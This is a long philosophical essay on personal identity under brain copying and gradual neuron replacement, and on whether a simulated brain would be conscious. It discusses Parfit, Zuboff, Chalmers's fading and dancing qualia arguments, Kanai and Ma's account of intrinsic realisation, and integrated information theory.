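The obvious objection is that a relation that works in only one direction isn't numerical identity. Wiley accepts this and says we should never have expected personal identity to behave like mathematical identity. But then his view is close to Parfit's. Both hold that each later person has a strong psychological link to Ada and that this link can branch. They differ mainly over whether to call the link identity.

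The view also doesn't directly tell Ada who she will become, which is what she would most want to know on Monday morning. Wiley says that asking who you will become is essentially nonsense, and that you should ask which future people will look back on you as themselves. That would give Ada two people to worry about, but it's not clear that their looking back on her explains why she should worry about them. People who falsely believe they were once Napoleon also look back on him as themselves, so the view still needs the right psychological link between the earlier and later person, which is what Parfit said mattered.

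### One subject for everybody

Zuboff avoids the contradiction by accepting that Lefty is Righty. In his view, universalism, there is only one subject of experience, and it is present wherever anything is conscious.

Zuboff begins with a variation on one of Parfit's examples, in which you can press a button to block the connection between the halves of your brain for an evening. You arrange for one half to hear a wonderful concert while the other studies something dreary. Will you have a good evening or a bad one? If a stroke had disabled either half, you would certainly have had the experience in the remaining half. Zuboff concludes that you will have both experiences, though neither will include the other, and in each half it will seem to you that you are having only that one.

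So one person can have experiences that are completely cut off from each other. Zuboff thinks an experience is yours because of the immediacy with which you feel it, and every experience has this immediacy for whoever is having it. If immediacy is all it takes, every experience is yours. We fail to notice this because we remember and compare only the experiences of one nervous system. Similarly, people who had seen only one red thing might suppose that nothing else could be red.

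The last step is the doubtful one. Every experience feels immediate to someone, but it doesn't follow that all experiences belong to the same person, just as it doesn't follow from every house being home to someone that all houses are home to the same person. Zuboff's argument works only if immediacy is a single quality that makes its owner the same person everywhere, and a critic will say that it only makes the owners alike in one respect.

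Zuboff also has an argument from probability, which he restated in *Finding Myself* (2025). As Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* explains, he imagines a hotel full of sleepers. In the hard game, someone wakes one sleeper at random. In the easy game, everyone wakes. If you wake up, you should think the game was probably the easy one. On the ordinary view, Zuboff says, your existence is like winning the hard game, because a particular one of about 200 million sperm had to reach the egg at your conception and at each of your ancestors' conceptions. For three conceptions, the chance is one in (2 × 10⁸)³, or one in 8 septillion. If universalism is true, you would have existed whichever sperm had reached the egg.

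Closer To Truth raises, but doesn't fully accept, the objection that only people who exist can wonder why they do. Zuboff replies that someone who exists can still draw the conclusion, just as the sleeper in the hotel can, even though she can reason only after waking up. He is right about the sleeper, because she existed before anyone woke her, so we can ask what her chances of being woken were. But on the ordinary view, nobody was waiting to be conceived, so it is unclear who was lucky. Zuboff's argument would also support other theories that guarantee your existence, such as one in which every soul was bound to receive a body.

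Universalism leaves us with the same practical problem. Zuboff accepts that joining two minds in one subject doesn't connect their nervous systems. If the copy has a headache, the woman at home won't notice it or know to fetch an aspirin. We would still need a way to distinguish the headaches she notices from the ones she doesn't, and most people now use "mine" for that.

### Pruss's sealed envelope

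In *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, Pruss (2006) argues that copying causes trouble even when only one person wakes up. He describes the paper as a draft whose arguments don't entirely convince him. He aims it at people who think psychological continuity is enough for identity and that copying a brain can preserve it.

Suppose a brain's state can be written as a long string of zeros and ones. A machine called the Combiner reads the brains of two people, A and B, one digit at a time, destroying them as it goes, and writes the result into a third brain. If the two digits match, it writes that digit. If they differ, it writes A's digit if it was set to X beforehand, and B's if it was set to Y. The third brain therefore matches A's on setting X and B's on setting Y, so a psychological theorist should say that A survives in the first case and B in the second.

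If the two brains are exactly alike, the digits always match and the Combiner never uses the setting, which could be written on a card in an envelope that nobody opens. Yet the theory still seems to imply that A survives if the card has X on it and B survives if it has Y. Survival would then depend on something that had no effect on anyone, whereas under a no-branching clause it could depend on what happened to somebody else.

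The theorist can reply that A and B have fused, and that a clause against branching should exclude fusion too, so neither survives. Pruss answers that on setting X the third brain is a copy of A's alone, because changing A's brain would have changed the result and changing B's would not. B's brain does help to cause the result, but he thinks that isn't enough, since a copying machine that ran on electricity from B's brain would not be copying B. The reply also implies that if B's brain had differed from A's by a single digit, A would have survived because there was no fusion, even though the machine would have produced exactly the same brain.

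The comparison with electricity seems unfair. A power supply carries no information about B's memories, whereas the Combiner reads every digit of B's brain and checks it against A's. If the brains differ by one digit, almost every digit still comes from both of them, so the theorist could say that this is very nearly a fusion too. The two cases would then differ only slightly, and we would have to draw a line between them somewhere. Parfit would say that where we draw it is a choice of words. The argument does more damage to someone who believes both that copying preserves identity and that identity is always a deep, definite fact. As Pruss says, it doesn't affect those who require memories to stay within a single brain.

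### Ada at home and in the laboratory

Suppose Ada went home on Monday after a harmless scan, and her copy woke up at noon on Tuesday and will be in severe pain that afternoon. The table gives each view's answers if a reliable scan counts as continuing Ada's mental life. Every row except Parfit's also relies on the assumption that Ada should fear pain for her own sake if she will be the one to feel it.

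| View | Who is Ada on Tuesday afternoon? | How many people was she on Monday morning? | What should she fear on Monday morning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-branching clause | Neither woman | One | Ceasing to exist because the copy wakes up |
| Closest continuer | The woman at home | One | Only what will happen to the woman at home |
| Lewis | Each is a different person called Ada | Two, but one by Lewis's way of counting | The copy's pain, since any fear she has is on behalf of both |
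| Branching identity | Both were Ada | One | Whatever will happen to either woman |
| Universalism | Both, and so is everyone else | One, who was also everyone else | All pain, whoever feels it |
| Parfit | The woman at home | One | The copy's pain about as much as her own, but both less than she naturally would |

An animalist would agree with the closest continuer theorist that Ada is the woman at home, because only that woman is the animal that lay down in the scanner. If identity is what matters, Ada has no purely selfish reason on either view to pay to prevent the copy's pain. The no-branching clause has the stranger implication that she should pay the laboratory never to wake the copy.

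Her reasons may also depend on when she hears about the pain. On Monday morning, Lewis would say that she shares her thoughts with the person who will suffer. By Monday evening she has gone home and their lives have separated, so she can be selfishly glad that she won't be the one who suffers.

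## Does replacing the brain piece by piece change the answer?

Much of the trouble in Ada's case arises because the copy can exist alongside her. If surgeons instead replace her neurons one at a time with artificial parts, there is normally only one candidate to be Ada. Many people who think a destructive scan would kill her believe she could survive this gradual replacement. Philosophers also use the procedure to argue that an artificial brain would be conscious. That argument needs to be kept separate from the one about survival because, as Chalmers (2014) points out in *Mind Uploading*, a perfect twin would have the same kind of experiences as you and still not be you.

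*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) describes a version in which a silicon chip replaces a single neuron. The chip detects the electrical and chemical signals that reach it, computes which signals the neuron would have sent in response, and sends them. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, their chips can exchange digital signals directly. The replacement continues until no neurons are left, but the brain's organisation stays the same throughout because each chip does exactly what its neuron did.

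Even gradual replacement would have to be fast. Wiley and Koene calculate that replacing the whole brain in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second, day and night, and doing it in one day would mean replacing a million a second.

### From slow replacement to a scan

Wiley and Koene argue against the view that Ada would survive slow replacement but not a scan, even if both procedures produced the same artificial brain, atom for atom. To make the two brains match, they suppose that the scan is used to build a physical network of artificial neurons, not to program an ordinary computer.

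They connect the two procedures through a third procedure, instant replacement. Artificial neurons settle beside Ada's own and learn to behave like them, and then a master switch replaces all of her neurons at once.

Slow and instant replacement differ only in speed. Suppose Ada survives when surgeons replace 10,000 of her neurons a second, and they keep shortening the interval between replacements until there is none. If she doesn't survive the instant version, either some tiny increase in speed is fatal, or each increase preserves a little less of her. Wiley and Koene find the first option arbitrary. The second implies that a procedure could create, say, 30 per cent of a new person, although the resulting brain is the same at every speed.

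Wiley and Koene then argue that instant replacement and a scan differ only in distance. Even an artificial neuron installed "in place" is 10 to 100 microns from the cell it replaces. Over a whole brain these shifts add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres, so they ask why a few metres across a room should matter. The total is misleading, because each replacement is still at most 100 microns from the original cell. But their argument only needs the claim that there is no plausible distance at which the move becomes fatal.

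Wiley and Koene conclude that Ada survives either all three procedures or none of them. They think she survives, partly because we treat different copies of a book as the same book. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that uploading would be possible if minds were abstract objects, as books are in this sense, but argues that it would otherwise be impossible and that the leading theories of identity treat minds as concrete things. The argument about speed and distance supports neither verdict, because someone who is sure that a scan would kill Ada could conclude that slow replacement would kill her too.

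### Overlapping parts and unbroken activity

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends the view that Ada could survive slow replacement but not a scan. He first points out that even if both procedures produce the same thing, Ada might survive only one of them, because survival also depends on history, as the case of her chance duplicate showed.

Speed seems to matter for ordinary objects. If a mechanic replaces your car's parts over many years, you still have the same car, but if he throws them all away overnight and assembles the same model from new parts, you have a new car. Weber explains this by arguing that a lasting object has to cause its own later existence from within, which philosophers call immanent causation. The existing parts carry the car through each gradual repair, whereas the old car contributes little or nothing to one built overnight from new parts.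 On this account, speed matters only as a sign of how much immanent causation there is.

Immanent causation comes in degrees, so Wiley and Koene could again ask where the border is. Weber notes that a chain of irrelevant differences can add up to a relevant one. This seems right, since we distinguish a repaired car from a new one even though nobody can say exactly how many parts a mechanic may replace in an afternoon before the car counts as new.

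It is less clear that people persist in the same way as cars. The artificial neurons have learned from Ada's own before the master switch operates, so her memories cause the ones they store. That is enough for Ada to survive on a psychological theory that accepts any reliable cause. Weber's reply will mainly persuade people who already think that physical continuity matters.

Another reply is that slow replacement keeps the brain active throughout. Each chip joins a working brain, and Ada could talk to the surgeons during the procedure, whereas a scan has to stop her brain first. Wiley and Koene answer that nobody has explained why a stream of consciousness should depend on the speed of replacement, and that there may be no such stream. The patients who recovered from extreme cold are also a problem for this reply, if their neurons really did stop.

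A defender could say that a person survives if either the brain's activity is unbroken or its parts stay the same. The cold patients kept their neurons, slow replacement keeps the activity going, and a scan preserves neither. This rule gives the popular verdicts, but its defender must explain why two such different things are each enough. It also implies that Ada could survive instant replacement, because her brain need not pause when the switch operates. Instant replacement would then differ from the scan in more than distance.

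### Parfit's combined spectrum

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a range of possible operations, each only slightly different from the one before, but he seems not to survive the last. In the first, surgeons replace none of his cells. In each later case they replace slightly more, and the new cells make the resulting person slightly less like Parfit and more like Greta Garbo at the age of 30. In the last, they destroy his brain and body and make a replica of Garbo from new matter.

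Parfit calls this the combined spectrum because it combines two simpler ones. In the psychological spectrum, surgeons change his memories and character but leave his brain in place, so someone who thinks survival depends on the body can say that he survives every case. In the physical spectrum, they replace his cells with exact duplicates, so someone who thinks survival depends on memory can say the same. Neither reply works for the combined spectrum, because nothing connects Parfit with the woman at the far end.

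If he survives the first cases and not the last, there could be a sharp border between them, where a few cells make the difference between life and death. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, because nobody could ever discover where the border was and nothing would explain why it was there. He concludes that in the middle cases "will that be me?" is an empty question, like the one about the revived club.

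If Parfit is right, the lack of a plausible border does not show that the two ends are the same. That weakens Wiley and Koene's argument, which relies on there being no plausible fatal speed or distance. They reply that everyone agrees a heap of sand differs from a single grain, whereas the dispute about uploading is over whether the two ends differ at all. This is fair, but it means they are only challenging opponents to give a reason why the ends differ, and anyone who accepts Weber's reason can leave the border vague.

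### Egan's jewel

Greg Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me" (1990) describes something close to instant replacement. Everyone in it has a small device, the jewel, implanted in their brain. The jewel receives the same sensory signals as the brain, and a training mechanism keeps correcting it until its outputs match the brain's. People usually have an operation in their twenties that gives the jewel control of the body, and surgeons then destroy the brain. People who have had the operation say they are still themselves.

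The narrator runs away from his operation at the last minute. His wife, who goes through with hers, writes to tell him how easy it was. He eventually books another, but two months before it the training mechanism fails and he can't control his body. He realises that he is the jewel. The operation goes ahead and destroys the brain, and he looks forward to living for ever.

The letter from the narrator's wife is no more reassuring than the grin of Parfit's wife at breakfast, since a jewel trained to match her would have written it anyway. Matching outputs could also hide a second mind, as with Dennett's Yorick and Hubert. Until the mechanism failed, the narrator could not tell whether he was the brain or the jewel.

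This raises a problem for instant replacement. If the artificial neurons are running as a network before the master switch operates, there may be two subjects in Ada's head, and the switch would destroy one of them. This would be the Branch-Line Case with a very short overlap. Slow replacement avoids the problem as long as each chip starts working only when it takes over from its neuron.

The jewel only has to match the brain's outputs, and it could produce them in a quite different way. Chalmers's chips have to preserve the brain's internal organisation, neuron by neuron. His arguments about consciousness depend on this stricter condition.

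### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache feels. Chalmers wants to show that any system with the same detailed organisation as a conscious brain has the same qualia, whatever it is made of. His first argument, applied to Ada, goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of her brain, with the same organisation, has no experience at all.
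2. Surgeons could turn her brain into this duplicate one neuron at a time, without changing its organisation.
3. Her experience would then have to disappear along the way, either at a single step or gradually.
4. It would not disappear at a single step, because replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, would not wipe out a whole field of vivid experience.
5. It would not fade gradually, because someone halfway through would be conscious and rational but completely wrong about her own experience.
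6. So the duplicate is conscious after all.

To support the fifth step, Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the procedure and watching a basketball game. Joe raves about the bright red uniforms but sees only a tepid pink. He complains of the noise when he hears only a distant rumble, and of a throbbing headache when he feels only the mildest twinge. His reasoning is sound, yet he can never find out that he is mistaken. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that Joe's experience hasn't faded.

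Chalmers's argument differs from the paradox of the heap because he allows that consciousness might fade by degrees. He objects to what the middle of the series would be like. He claims only that we have no good reason to think fading qualia could happen in the actual world, not that they are contradictory.

### Dancing qualia

The first argument leaves open whether the duplicate's experiences differ from Ada's, for example whether it sees blue where she sees red. Chalmers's second argument is meant to rule out such differences.

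1. Suppose that the duplicate sees blue where Ada sees red.
2. Divide the replacement into ten stages. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must make a noticeable difference. For simplicity, let it be the first.
3. Surgeons build the silicon circuit for that stage and install it beside the neural circuit it would replace, with a switch between them.
4. Flipping the switch changes what Ada sees, perhaps all the way from red to blue.
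5. The two circuits do the same job, so she behaves and judges just as she would have if nobody had touched the switch.
6. Her experience could therefore change back and forth while she was paying full attention, without her noticing anything.

Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading, so he rejects the first step. He keeps the circuit small because switching half the brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier colour to compare with the new one. The argument can't rule out a very slight difference, such as one between two neighbouring shades of red, and differences too small to notice at each stage could add up over ten stages.

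Chalmers has since changed his mind and now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two, according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025).

### Would she have to notice?

Both arguments rely on the principle that a rational person who is paying attention would notice a large change in her experience. But in these cases Ada could not notice such a change even if it happened, because noticing would change how her brain works, and the chips are defined to keep that the same. Her failure to notice is therefore not evidence that her experience stayed the same.

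The evidence for the principle has to come from ordinary life, where experience and brain function change together. Chalmers says that people falling asleep do not believe they are wide awake and having intense experiences. This doesn't show what would happen if experience changed and function did not. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar objection to the second argument. He doesn't find it absurd that introspection would miss a real difference in experience if the front of the brain received exactly the same signals.

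Chalmers replies that without the principle we could not rule out that our own colours are dancing now, since the molecules in our neurons change all the time. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue can answer that these changes leave the neurons alive, whereas replacing them with a chip does not. Chalmers sees no principled reason to draw the line between living tissue and chips.

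People can be very wrong about their own experience. Blind patients with Anton syndrome, for example, insist that they can see. Chalmers says that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works perfectly. Mogensen reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that Joe's introspection is failing badly, and that calling it healthy because it functions normally assumes the point at issue.

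In his own reply, Mogensen compares the procedure to gradually replacing the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, if an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, it may become indeterminate whether Joe has his original vivid experience, but he never has a pale pink one instead. Mogensen therefore avoids saying that Joe is wrong about a faded experience.

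This reply has two drawbacks. It requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which many philosophers find impossible to imagine. It also requires experience to depend on the brain as a whole. Otherwise, if surgeons replaced only the neurons that handle vision, Joe would be blind but fully conscious in other ways, and sure that he could see.

Mogensen defends the sudden disappearance of experience for those who think that even vague words have exact but unknowable borders. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in fainter and fainter pencil, the socks described stay bright yellow until the writing is too faint to be a sentence at all. A vivid experience might likewise end without first becoming dim.

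### The voice that speaks on

John Searle, the philosopher best known for arguing that running a program is not enough to have a mind, imagines a different outcome. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, your experience shrinks as silicon replaces your brain, and you notice. When the doctors hold up a red object, you want to cry out that you are going blind. Instead you hear your voice say, out of your control, "I see a red object in front of me."

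This subject is right about her experience but can't tell anyone. Chalmers objects that her brain has nothing to form the new thoughts with. Her remaining neurons do exactly what they would have done if she could see, and Searle surely doesn't think that the chips produce her panic. The objection doesn't apply to the trapped passengers in Dennett's and Egan's stories, because each has a whole brain or device whose activity has diverged from that of the one in control. To keep his story, Searle would have to accept that thoughts can change without any change in how the brain works.

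The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a chip test, in which surgeons would replace a part of the brain that supports consciousness with a chip and ask the patient whether anything has changed. If the patient reports that part of their experience has gone, this suggests that chips of that kind can't support it.

A report of loss would be informative, but it would also show that the chip had not done everything the old tissue did. If it had, the patient would report no change whether or not she had lost anything. Chalmers makes the same point about his switch. He says the experiment is unnecessary because we already know he would report a constant shade of red. He expects that making this report would convince him even more firmly, but both his theory and Searle's predict it.

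The same difficulty affects a recent reply from outside physicalism. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, hold that consciousness is fundamental and that a living body, which continually produces and maintains itself, is how an individual subject appears from outside. They predict that as chips replaced a person's neurons, she would undergo "progressive depersonalization". Her behaviour would stay the same, but her thoughts would feel increasingly mechanical and foreign until only "a speaking automaton" remained.

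Bekkers and Ciaunica cite, as partial evidence, people with artificial limbs, one of whom described "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But an artificial limb does not send the brain the signals a living one would, and its wearers can say that it feels strange. The chips would send the same signals as the old neurons, and the patient would say she felt fine. Bekkers and Ciaunica accept that an unchanged report after complete replacement would count against their view. But they also predict unchanged behaviour, which includes what she says, so they should either withdraw that concession or expect the evidence to count against their view.

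### Could a chip do everything a neuron does?

All these arguments assume that artificial parts could do the same job as neurons, but that may be impossible. A part that reproduced a neuron's chemical signalling and its changes with learning might have to be very much like a living cell.

Chalmers replies that his principle covers only systems that have the same organisation. If silicon can't reproduce that organisation, the principle doesn't apply to silicon, but that doesn't make it false. Mogensen agrees that the principle is conditional in this way. So Chalmers's arguments could succeed without applying to any machine that anyone could build.

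The replacement arguments also apply most directly to chips that are physically connected in the same way as the neurons they replace. In an ordinary computer, a few processors could do the work of billions of neurons by updating numbers in memory. Chalmers thinks his argument extends to such cases, and even to one person who does the work of every neuron in turn and keeps records on paper, as long as the causal organisation survives. A critic could accept everything he says about the chips but deny that the causal organisation survives in these other cases.

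## Is a simulated brain conscious, or only a description of one?

Even if a brain made of silicon chips would be conscious, a program on an ordinary computer might only calculate what a brain would do. John Searle objected that nothing inside a computer gets wet when it simulates a storm. A simulated stomach doesn't digest anything either, so by the same reasoning a simulated brain need not feel pain.

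### Is a mind like a storm or like a sum?

The usual reply is that, for some things, a simulation is the real thing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that mimics the circuits of a pocket calculator. If you type 2 + 2, the program really adds the numbers and answers 4. Digital money is also real money, although a simulated curry is not a real curry.

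A simulation keeps the abstract pattern of a process but not its material. A storm consists of moving air and water, so a simulation of one is not a storm. Addition requires only the pattern, so gears, transistors or a person with a pencil can all do it.

The storm objection therefore assumes that consciousness is like a storm, while the reply assumes that it is like addition. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that the comparison proves nothing either way. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, one of their co-authors, agrees in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, although he is sceptical about conscious computers. He says that simulating something is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is enough to produce it. Computation is enough for chess but not for digestion, and whether it is enough for consciousness is disputed.

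The brain processes information, but it also burns sugar, warms the skull and produces electric fields. Calling information processing the brain's job doesn't show which of these activities consciousness depends on.

Another reply is that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person caught in it. Seth answers that this assumes a simulated person can feel, which is the question at issue. He is right, but the example does show that parts of a simulation can affect one another. Simulated water can make a simulated body float, whether or not anyone feels it.

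### Four ways to match a brain

In June 2026, Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argued that the storm objection runs together several different relations between a machine and a brain. They distinguish four:

- In external simulation, an observer interprets the states of one system as representing the states of another. The numbers in a climate model represent temperatures and pressures because scientists read them that way.
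- In implementation, a system's physical states correspond to the states of a computation and change as the computation requires. This has to hold for every input and disturbance that the computation covers, and not only for the one run that happened.
- In intrinsic realisation, a system implements a computation and the states that correspond to it are the system's own. Each of them makes a difference to how the system behaves and how it responds when something disturbs it, whatever anyone calls it.
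- In duplication, a system reproduces the relevant physical make-up of another as well as its organisation. A duplicate of Ada's brain would be biological.

One machine can stand in several of these relations to the same brain. Scientists might read an emulation's memory as a record of Ada's neurons, which makes it an external simulation, while its physical states also realise the organisation of her brain, which makes it an intrinsic realisation. Kanai and Ma hold that if consciousness is a matter of computation, it requires intrinsic realisation; external simulation isn't enough, and duplication isn't necessary. The storm objection shows that an emulation is not a duplicate, which nobody disputes.

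### Could a bucket of water run your mind?

Kanai and Ma define intrinsic realisation so strictly because of a problem the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised in 1988. If a system implements a computation whenever someone can match its states to the computation's states, then almost everything implements every computation.

Suppose a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B. Over four seconds, the molecules in a bucket of water, an example Seth traces to Ian Hinckfuss, pass through four different arrangements. If we label the arrangements at one and three seconds "A" and those at two and four seconds "B", the water has gone through the machine's states in the right order. We can do the same for a much longer computation, because the molecules keep moving into new arrangements and we can label each one however we like. If running the right program were enough for consciousness, the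 bucket would have both Ada's headache and everyone else's.

The standard answer is that the labels fit only what actually happened. Suppose the machine moves from A to B when someone presses a button and otherwise stays in A. We can label the water to match a run in which someone pressed the button, but we can't learn from those labels what the water would have done if no one had. A real implementation must also do the right thing in the cases that didn't happen. Its states must cause one another, as one gear in a clock turns the next.

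Kanai and Ma think that even this may not be enough. An observer might find a code that works for every input even though the groups of states it picks out play no part in how the system works. The code would then do what the system was supposed to do. So they require that the system's own causal processes keep its states distinct, that interventions change those states in lawful ways, that the present state and input determine the next state, and that renaming the states makes no difference.

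It is hard to exclude the bucket without also excluding the computer. Seth reports that the philosopher Derek Shiller proposes similar restrictions, including that a system's parts must play their roles through their own causal powers. Shiller argues that present artificial neural networks don't meet them. In a simulated brain, a "neuron" may be only a few numbers in memory, and it is debatable whether those numbers have causal powers of their own.

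### Same behaviour, different insides

Kanai and Ma use a tiny machine to show what a match in behaviour can miss. It has two memory cells, *x* and *y*, each holding 0 or 1. At every step it displays *x* and receives an input of 0 or 1. It then updates both cells together. The new *x* is the old *y*, and the new *y* is 1 if the old *x* and the input differ, and 0 if they are the same. Here is a short run:

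| Step | *x* (displayed) | *y* | Input received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Another machine could work only by looking up answers. It would store a list of every possible sequence of inputs, with the digit to display after each one. For the inputs 1, 0, 0, for example, the listed digit is 0. The list would be enormous, since there are over a million sequences of 20 inputs, but an ideal version would give the same output as the memory machine for every sequence. Unlike the bucket, it would therefore get the counterfactual cases right, at least in its behaviour.

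In earlier work, Kanai and Ma proposed a mathematical test for when two internal states are the same. Let *b*(*s*, *w*) be the output a machine displays if it starts in state *s* and receives the inputs *w*. Two states *s* and *t* are equivalent if *b*(*s*, *w*) = *b*(*t*, *w*) for every possible sequence *w*, so that no future inputs would reveal a difference between them.

The memory machine has four states, one for each combination of *x* and *y*. No two are equivalent, because the machine displays *x* immediately and the present value of *y* one step later, whatever the input. The look-up machine has a separate state for every sequence of inputs so far, but most of these are redundant. For example, the memory machine has *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 after the input 1, and again after the inputs 1, 0, 0. The look-up machine is at different places in its list on these two occasions, but it would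 display the same things from then on if given the same inputs, so the test merges the two places. Once the test has merged all such places, the look-up machine also has four states, with the same rules for moving between them.

So the test covers everything the machines would display, but not how they produce it. If you hold *y* at 1 in the memory machine, it displays 1 from the next step onwards, whatever the input. You can't do this to the look-up machine, because no part of it stores *y*. Kanai and Ma therefore propose a stricter test, which also covers how each state would respond to interventions on a machine's internal parts and what readings of those parts would show. The two machines have the same structure by the original test but not by the stricter one.

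Kanai and Ma also consider a circuit that uses a new pair of parts for every step. It gives the same outputs as the memory machine until it runs out of parts. But to hold *y* at 1, you would have to fix a different part at every step, because no single part stores *y* throughout. The circuit has no feedback loop, so it would differ from the memory machine in a way that matters under a theory on which consciousness depends on feedback. They leave open whether such a theory is right.

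### What their result proves

Kanai and Ma's main result is that if consciousness depends only on a system's intrinsic causal and computational organisation, then a simulation with the same organisation as a conscious brain has the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, but it clarifies what critics must show. Calling something a simulation doesn't establish that it lacks consciousness, so critics must identify something that the simulation lacks and explain why consciousness needs it.

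Brains are noisy, and no machine will match one exactly, so Kanai and Ma add an approximate version. It assumes that small differences in organisation make only small differences to consciousness: if two systems' organisation differs by less than ε, their conscious properties differ by less than *L*ε, where *L* is a fixed number. This assumption could be false. If consciousness appears suddenly at some threshold, a slight inaccuracy might remove it. Their formal framework also covers only deterministic machines that have finitely many states and change in separate steps, and it has not yet been extended to anything like a brain.

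Kanai and Ma do not show that consciousness depends only on organisation, or that an ordinary computer can have the organisation of a brain. They also do not say at which scale to compare the computer with the brain. We can describe the same computer in terms of voltages, memory cells or simulated neurons, and Kanai and Ma's conditions may allow more than one of these descriptions. A critic who thinks that only the voltages belong to the computer itself can accept their argument and still deny that the simulated brain is conscious.

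Chandaria and colleagues add that someone has to show that a computer can reproduce the brain's activity, and that we could build such a computer. This doesn't follow from the Church–Turing thesis, though people often infer it from there. The thesis is that an idealised computer can carry out any systematic procedure for calculating something, and whether the brain's activity amounts to such a procedure is a separate question.

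It seems fair to ask critics what a simulated brain lacks, but they can ask in return why having the same organisation as a brain should be enough for consciousness. Chalmers's fading and dancing qualia arguments are the best-known attempts to answer that question.

### A theory that says what is missing

The most precise case against simulated consciousness comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. A system's present state limits what its past could have been and what its future can be. Φ (the Greek letter phi) is how much of this influence on itself the system would lose if it were cut into parts in the least damaging way. A heap of sand would lose almost nothing, because its grains hardly act as a whole, while a network whose varied parts keep affecting one another could lose a great deal. According to the theory, Φ measures how conscious a system is,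 and the detailed structure of causes and effects determines what its experience is like.

Whether a simulated brain is conscious depends on the causal structure of the physical machine, not that of the program. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains, a computer can simulate a causal structure without having it. A program may represent billions of neurons that all affect one another, while the processor running it fetches one instruction after another.

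*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applied the theory to pairs of small systems built from on-off units, where one system is a basic computer that simulates the other. Chandaria and colleagues give the figures for one pair. The simulated system is a network of four units with feedback between them, and its Φ is 391.25 "intrinsic bits", the theory's unit of measurement. The computer has 117 units and always produces the same output as the network, but its Φ is less than 6.

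Findlay and colleagues conclude that two systems can be functionally equivalent without having the same experience, whatever the simulated system does. A digital computer could therefore behave as we do, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experiences. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch had already drawn this conclusion about a flawless simulation of a human brain.

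The theory allows silicon to be conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that a computer would probably break down into many small causal parts whatever software it ran, but that an artificial brain whose causal structure was very like a natural brain's would be conscious as we are. So on this theory, a copy of Ada built with the right kind of chips could be in pain, while the same copy run as a program on an ordinary computer would feel none, though both would say that it hurt.

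### Replies to the Findlay result

Findlay and colleagues calculated their values from the theory. Nobody has detected experience in the four-unit network, and it is hard to see how anybody could. Their result therefore shows what the theory implies, and that implication may be a reason to doubt it. Chandaria and colleagues also describe a lattice of six on-off units with a Φ of 11,452. If the theory is true, this lattice is far more conscious than the 117-unit computer, whatever the computer is running.

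Chandaria and colleagues also point out that the network and the computer produce the same outputs by different procedures. A functionalist who thinks the procedure matters therefore never had to say they were alike in experience. This is a good reply to the example, but it helps less with a whole brain emulation, which would reproduce many of the brain's internal steps as well as its behaviour.

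Defenders of the theory also have examples of systems that match in more than their outputs. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), two systems can go through the same sequence of overall states and still differ in causal structure, because their parts interact differently. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes three systems of three units that all go from 000 to 100 to 010, but one of them splits into two separate entities, each with a low Φ. A functionalist who cares only about the sequence of overall states has to disagree with the theory about this case. A functionalist who follows Kanai and Ma can say that the systems are organised differently, because they would respond differently if someone interfered with their parts.

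A more general objection is the unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. A network with feedback can be unfolded into one that behaves the same way without feedback, like the circuit that uses each part only once. Under integrated information theory, the original is conscious and the unfolded version is hardly conscious or not conscious at all. But both would give the same answers to any question about their experiences, so no experiment that relied on what its subjects said or did could show that the theory was right about this difference.

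Kanai and Ma reply that the argument shows only that the two networks behave alike, and that their own stricter test can tell the networks apart. That is true, but the test shows only that one network has a loop and the other doesn't, not that the loop matters to experience. Their approach therefore faces much the same problem as integrated information theory. Supporters of either approach could answer that we should test theories on people, whose reports we have good reason to trust, and then extend the most successful theory to machines. Reports still couldn't confirm that the theory holds for machines.

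Kanai and Ma also question how the theory divides up a computer. Its supporters treat the pieces of hardware as the basic units. Kanai and Ma object that this choice is made from outside the system, and that the units that matter to the system's own workings might be combinations of hardware elements. The theory also allows a system to be conscious at only one scale, the one at which Φ is highest. If that rule is wrong, simulated neurons might support experience at their own scale, whatever the transistors were doing.

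Kanai and Ma don't claim to have refuted the rule, and giving it up creates a problem. If a system can be conscious at several scales at once, Ada's own head might contain several overlapping subjects, and we would need another reason to say there is only one.

### Does a mind have to be alive?

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* classes integrated information theory as neither computational nor distinctively biological. Seth's answer to what a simulation lacks is life. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. (Searle used the same name for the view that consciousness is a higher-level feature of the brain that arises from its lower-level biology, much as digestion is a feature of the stomach.)

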